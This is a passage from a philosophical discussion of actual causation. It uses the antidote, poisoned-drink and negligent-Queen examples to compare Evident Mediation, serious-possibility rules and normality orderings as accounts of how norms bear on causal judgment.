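| X = 1 if | the bodyguard adds the antidote | the assassin poisons the drink |
| Y = 1 if | the colleague adds no poison | the backup poisons the drink |
| N = 1 if | the antidote neutralizes poison | the assassin's poison takes effect |
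| Z = 1 if | the victim survives | the victim dies |
| Equations | Y = 1 − X, N = min(X, 1 − Y), Z = max(N, Y) | Y = 1 − X, N = min(X, 1 − Y), Z = max(N, Y) |
| Actual values | X = 1, Y = 0, N = 1, Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0, N = 1, Z = 1 |

N partially mediates in both stories, so Evident Mediation requires including N in both models. The assassin surely caused the death, whatever poison the backup carried. A definition that uses only the equations and actual values of these models must therefore also count the antidote as a cause of survival. Avoiding that result would require finding another event that belongs in only one of the models.

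McDonald is willing to accept that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Following Blanchard and Schaffer, she suggests that people resist saying so because it would normally imply approval of the bodyguard, who also brought about the threat and so doesn't deserve it. This explanation is less convincing in her own version of the story, where the bodyguard spills the antidote by accident. If he had spilled it into coffee that someone had independently poisoned, we would readily say that the antidote saved the victim, even though he would deserve no praise. McDonald concedes that theories with defaults have an advantage for anyone who is sure that the antidote is not a cause. She thinks this is the only reason to prefer Gallow's 2021 theory to hers.

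### The Queen and the gardener

Evident Mediation isn't meant to deal with omissions. If the Queen had watered your plants, they would have lived, so her failure to water them is a but-for cause of their death, and no conservative addition to the model can change that. The only remedy is to leave her out of the model. Blanchard and Schaffer's rule about serious possibilities lets them do this, since nobody takes seriously the possibility that she will water your plants.

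The rule is harder to apply when two neighbors could both easily have watered the flowers but only one had promised to. If it is not a serious possibility that the other neighbor waters them, that seems to be because nobody expected her to. The modeler would then be relying on the same norm as the ordering did, but with less flexibility, because a variable is either in the model or out of it and can't represent a lesser cause. McDonald points out that if people's interests determine which possibilities are serious, a realist about actual causation can't use the rule.

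Kept promises are also a problem. If a neighbor is so reliable that nobody takes seriously the possibility of her breaking her promise to water the flowers, the model can't represent her failing to water them, so her watering can't count as a cause of their survival. The normality threshold gave the same unwelcome result.

Nappo uses the Queen to argue that choosing variables and ordering worlds are really one problem. Start with a model in which the plants die if the gardener doesn't water them, then add the Queen. We can either rank her watering as abnormal or remove her variable as irrelevant, and both require a judgment about what is normal. (Nappo says that the model with the Queen matches the one for overdetermination. In fact it matches the wet forest, since the plants die only if both fail to water them, but his argument doesn't depend on this.)

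### Bias or selection

Blanchard and Schaffer don't deny that norms affect what people say about causes. In the draft that Nappo quotes, they distinguish intuitions that come from competence with the concept of causation from those that come from general biases in thinking. They say that similar biases affect judgments of probability, and that nobody would respond by adding defaults to the probability calculus.

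The comparison is imperfect because we can check judgments of probability against the probability calculus. For actual causation, the main evidence is people's judgments, and Blanchard and Schaffer rely on them to reject the three-variable coffee model. They therefore need a reason to trust people about the antidote but not about the professor who took a pen against the rules. The equations provide a possible reason. The professor's and the assistant's actions were both but-for causes of the shortage, and the rule about pens did not change how the shortage depended on them. In the antidote case, there was no poison to neutralize, whatever the rules were.

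An account based on bias also has to explain why breaking a rule lowers an action's causal rating when either of two actions would have been enough. A bias toward imagining some alternatives more readily than others could explain the drop, since the necessity and sufficiency measure predicts it from such a tendency. Halpern replies to Blanchard and Schaffer that people seem to take normality into account and that an ordering is useful for grading causes. But the same experiments are compatible with Blanchard and Schaffer's view that normality affects how people judge causes and is not part of causation itself.

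Nappo thinks norms do something more useful than bias our judgments, because they help us select among causes. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a lit match, but we call the match the cause because oxygen is always there. Selecting causes in this way helps us decide whom to blame and where to intervene. He thinks modelers struggle to find an ordering for his train examples because this selection happens before anyone builds a model. The stories already leave out the weather, the temperature and everything else that was normal.

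This works well for the Queen and the oxygen, which both made a difference to the outcome. It doesn't explain the unpoisoned coffee, where the question is whether the antidote is a cause at all, and the neutralization variable settles that without any norm. Selection can also continue after someone has told the story. In the pen experiments, the story had already narrowed the candidates to two people, but changing the rule still changed how readers rated each of them.
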